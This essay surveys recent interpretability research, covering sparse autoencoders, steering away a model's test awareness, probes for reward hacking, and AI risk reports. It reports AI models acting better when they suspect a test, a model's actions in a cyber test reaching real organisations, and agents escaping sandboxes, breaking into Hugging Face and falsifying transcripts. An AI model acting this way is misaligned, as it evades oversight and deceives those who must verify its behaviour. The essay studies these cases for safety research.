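DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The team hoped these would turn any activation into a list of readable features, which would have made many other problems in interpretability far easier. The method scaled to leading models, and the team found designs that reconstructed activations more accurately with the same number of active features.

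These improvements were hard to interpret. In one common test, researchers replace the model's activations with the autoencoder's rewriting of them and measure how much predictive ability remains. Suppose a model's loss is normally 2.0, and rises to 10.0 when researchers delete the activations and to 2.4 when they use the rewriting. The rewriting then recovers (10.0 − 2.4) / (10.0 − 2.0) = 95% of the loss. A better autoencoder might recover 97%, but safety researchers can't tell from either figure whether the missing part contains what they are looking for. Nanda and colleagues say this work taught them little about whether autoencoders could provide the readable representation they wanted.

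They learned more by testing autoencoders on tasks. One was classification, where the usual tool is a linear probe. A probe takes the model's activation *h* and computes

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

Researchers fit the weights *w* and the constant *b* to labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. A sparse-autoencoder probe replaces *h* with the activity of a few readable features. The team predicted that a classifier made of readable features would do better on data unlike its training examples, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, the removal of specific knowledge from a model.

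Autoencoders were more useful for finding things that researchers had not thought to look for. To train a probe, someone must already have a concept and examples of it. An autoencoder produces a long list of candidate features without being given a concept, which probably explains why it could help the teams in the auditing game, who didn't know what they were looking for.

The poor results are evidence against a particular tool, but they don't show that a model's computation has no simpler description. The features that best re-express a model's activations may not be the ones the model computes with. Cammarata's argument for reading neurons directly depends on a similar distinction.

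Nanda gives an older example of why researchers need such tests. A group led by David Bau edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the edited model gave train directions to Rome, so the researchers seemed to have rewritten a stored fact. Later work found that if a prompt said "I love the Eiffel Tower" and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model also answered Rome. The edit had apparently added a very strong association that overrode the old one. The train directions were consistent with both explanations, and only a further test distinguished them.

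### Suppressing a model's awareness of tests

DeepMind's main example of practical work comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tested it in 100 scenarios designed to elicit misaligned behaviour. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that the model took the misaligned action in none of them, but said in over 80% that it suspected a test. This result was therefore weak evidence about what the model would do when it believed a situation was real.

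Anthropic's interpretability researchers looked for directions in the model's activations that carried this suspicion. Some came from comparing two sentences, "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". If *v* is the difference between the model's activations on the two sentences, researchers can subtract a multiple of it while the model runs:

*h*′ = *h* − α*v*

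The number α sets the steering strength. When steering reduced the model's suspicion that it was being tested, the model mentioned tests less often. Its rate of misaligned actions was between 0 and 5% in most settings but rose to 8 or 9% for some directions. Steering along random directions had neither effect, so general disruption doesn't explain these results.

The two companies describe the result differently. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* portrays Sonnet 4.5 as deliberately choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. According to Henry, Anthropic thinks recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. Even at its worst, the steered model did no worse than its predecessor, which misbehaved about 11% of the time. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because both predict more misbehaviour when the model suspects a test less strongly.

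Researchers could show that the original score was misleading by steering along one direction, without knowing how the model recognises a test or how many heuristics contribute. But the rate of misbehaviour under steering isn't an upper limit, because the model may still have partly represented the situation as a test in a form that the chosen directions did not capture.

### Anthropic's shift towards monitoring and investigation

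*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes full reverse engineering as the former aim of Anthropic's team. The team now favours work that could affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It concentrates on detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and on tracing the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research into how models think and how they generalise from training.

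One reason is that reading a model's text may become a less reliable way to catch problems, which would make methods that inspect activations more urgent. Lindsey cites OpenAI's findings on GPT-6 Astra, and adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

A second reason is that a series of incidents needed explaining. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines one of them. The UK AI Security Institute had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model's actions went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. Investigators want to know what the model took the situation to be when it acted, and which details influenced it. Lindsey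 considers these natural questions for interpretability.

The post also argues that developers need to anticipate how training will shape a model. According to Lindsey, alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

These reasons concern what safety work now requires, and they would be just as strong if models ran on a few clean algorithms. The heuristics finding therefore explains little of Anthropic's change. The point about narrow contexts is the most closely related to that finding, since a model made of many local rules might learn good behaviour one context at a time. But that is only a possible explanation of Lindsey's observation, which Lindsey offers as a reason to study training.

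*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that suits the new priorities. It trains two copies of the model under study, one to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the description has to carry useful information. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. AI agents with the tool also did better than those without it on a benchmark that required them to investigate a deliberately misaligned model.

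The tool describes what an activation contains but doesn't explain the computation that produced it. The researchers warn that they can't trace a description back to a particular part of the activation, and that the first copy may add things that aren't in the activation, so they checked their findings with other methods. A sparse autoencoder has the opposite weakness, since its features are exact numbers that someone still has to interpret.

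Other groups also do pragmatic interpretability. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers were working on it. Goodfire, the company behind the most optimistic claims about readable neurons, also builds monitors that don't depend on reading most of them. Its *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies cheating on a task, and probes that can detect the cheating as it happens.

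### Gao's case for the ambitious goal

Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, defended the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published in the same month as DeepMind's announcement. He was giving his own opinion, not necessarily his team's. He concedes that full understanding may be impossible, but thinks the potential benefit justifies the attempt.

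Gao compares current methods to debugging software with print statements. The programmer prints a few values, makes a guess and tries again, and the resulting picture can be misleading. A debugger lets the programmer pause the program and inspect its state, which often exposes several wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to help in the same way. For example, an account of how the suspicion affected Sonnet 4.5's choices might show whether the model was trying to pass the test or had only been reminded of its principles.

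Gao also argues that future models will probably be very different from today's, and that developers who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working. He likens using such a method to fixing a program by changing settings until the fault disappears. For example, subtracting a direction worked on Sonnet 4.5, but this alone gives no reason to expect it to work on a model that represents tests differently.

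Critics often say that the ambitious goal is too vague to measure. Gao replies that researchers can measure progress towards it in two ways, neither of which is close to its limit.

- Feature quality: researchers replace a feature's activity with predictions made from its explanation, as Tigges and colleagues did with neurons, and check how well the model still performs.
- Circuit faithfulness: researchers test whether a proposed circuit is both necessary and sufficient, ideally by causal scrubbing. This replaces a component's activity with its activity on another input that the explanation treats as equivalent.

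Suppose a neuron is thought to record only whether a string opened with a single or a double quotation mark. Causal scrubbing would replace the neuron's activity with its activity on an unrelated string that opened with the same mark. If the model's output changes, the neuron must also carry other information. The OpenAI experiments used a weaker test, which set everything outside a circuit to its average.

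Researchers who adopt stricter tests can be at a social disadvantage, because their results may look no more impressive than older ones. Gao wants the field to reward rigour more. His next milestone is a fully interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, released in 2018. Researchers could learn from it how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

The gap between GPT-1 and current models makes this a long project. One supporter suggests in the comments that research should count as "promising" if it could produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Nanda objects partly because there may not be ten years, so he and the supporter could agree about how complex models are and still choose different work.

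Cammarata's results make the ambitious goal seem somewhat closer, since researchers may not need a second network to find readable parts. But Henry points out that Goodfire's essay is cautious in its claims about its largest models. The essay calls its graph of a trillion-parameter model "a hand-picked slice" and says that full audits at this scale have not begun.

### Whether practical scores displace understanding

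A method can uncover a real mechanism without improving any safety score, as with the discovery that a language model adds numbers by rotation. A team that continues only the projects whose scores improve will tend to drop such work, and the projects it keeps may not explain how the model works. Interpretability methods also take extra effort, so they may compare poorly on both effort and results with methods that don't use a model's internals. A practical team could then end up without the best scores or a better understanding of models.

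The sparse-autoencoder work suggests that scores and understanding need not conflict. The classification task tested a scientific claim, that readable features would generalise better, and gave evidence against it. Nanda and colleagues also leave room for curiosity-driven projects, as long as researchers test their ideas often enough to avoid getting lost in them.

In the comments on the announcement, one critic objected to choosing research by its expected impact. The critic argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would change, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to pay off within ten years. The critic also said that much of AI safety no longer tries for the kind of breakthrough that could solve the problem.

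Another commenter answered that most progress comes from small improvements, and that many people do believe such improvements can greatly reduce the risk from AI. Someone else doubted that curiosity is a safe guide, because it also drove much of the AI progress that created the danger. A third reply cited the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who argued that a scientific approach gains status by solving problems the field already considers urgent.

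This argument depends on whether partial measures can be enough. We can't determine that from the number of heuristics in a model, which affects how much work a complete explanation would take.

Relying on signals without understanding them also raises a technical concern. If developers use a probe to detect bad behaviour and then train the model until the probe stops reacting, training may remove the signal but leave the behaviour. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that this limits what practical methods can achieve. Someone who understood the mechanism could correct the cause instead, and bad behaviour may be harder to hide from a full explanation. Developers can slow the problem by using the probe only to compare models, not to train them, though choosing the models that score best still favours, to some extent, those whose bad behaviour the probe misses.

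### What assurance the newer methods can offer

An internal monitor provides evidence that doesn't depend on what a model writes. An incident in July 2026 shows why this is valuable. AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident, relying mainly on about 1,300 transcripts and a message board that the agents had used.

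The agents had researched how to edit those transcripts. According to Henry, METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out that it had missed better falsifications. METR's 91-page report does not contain the word "interpretability". By then nobody could query the main model involved, so investigators could not compare what the agents wrote with what the model had computed.

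An internal monitor might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI believes its ordinary monitoring of written reasoning, had it been running, would have raised an alarm more than a day earlier. DeepMind's team also warns that most existing interpretability techniques struggle with large models that act over long periods in complex environments, as happened in the break-in. Henry adds that Bailey and colleagues stopped a probe from detecting anything, but only with access to the probe or control over the model's training.

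A developer arguing that its models are safe therefore has to combine these methods with other evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does this for the company's models as of the summer of 2026. It considers it "very unlikely" that the models have severe, general misalignment that Anthropic has not noticed. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, an analysis of how the company trained the current models, and an assessment of their alignment. It also admits that the models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that some misalignment may appear only in contexts that are hard to find.

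Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

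The review was fairly lightweight, and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but METR states that Anthropic removed nothing and that the conclusions did not change.

A judgement that rests on a model's limited capabilities has to be made again for each stronger model. If METR is right, Anthropic will need better evidence from its monitoring and alignment tests as its models improve, even if nobody ever fully explains how any of those models works.
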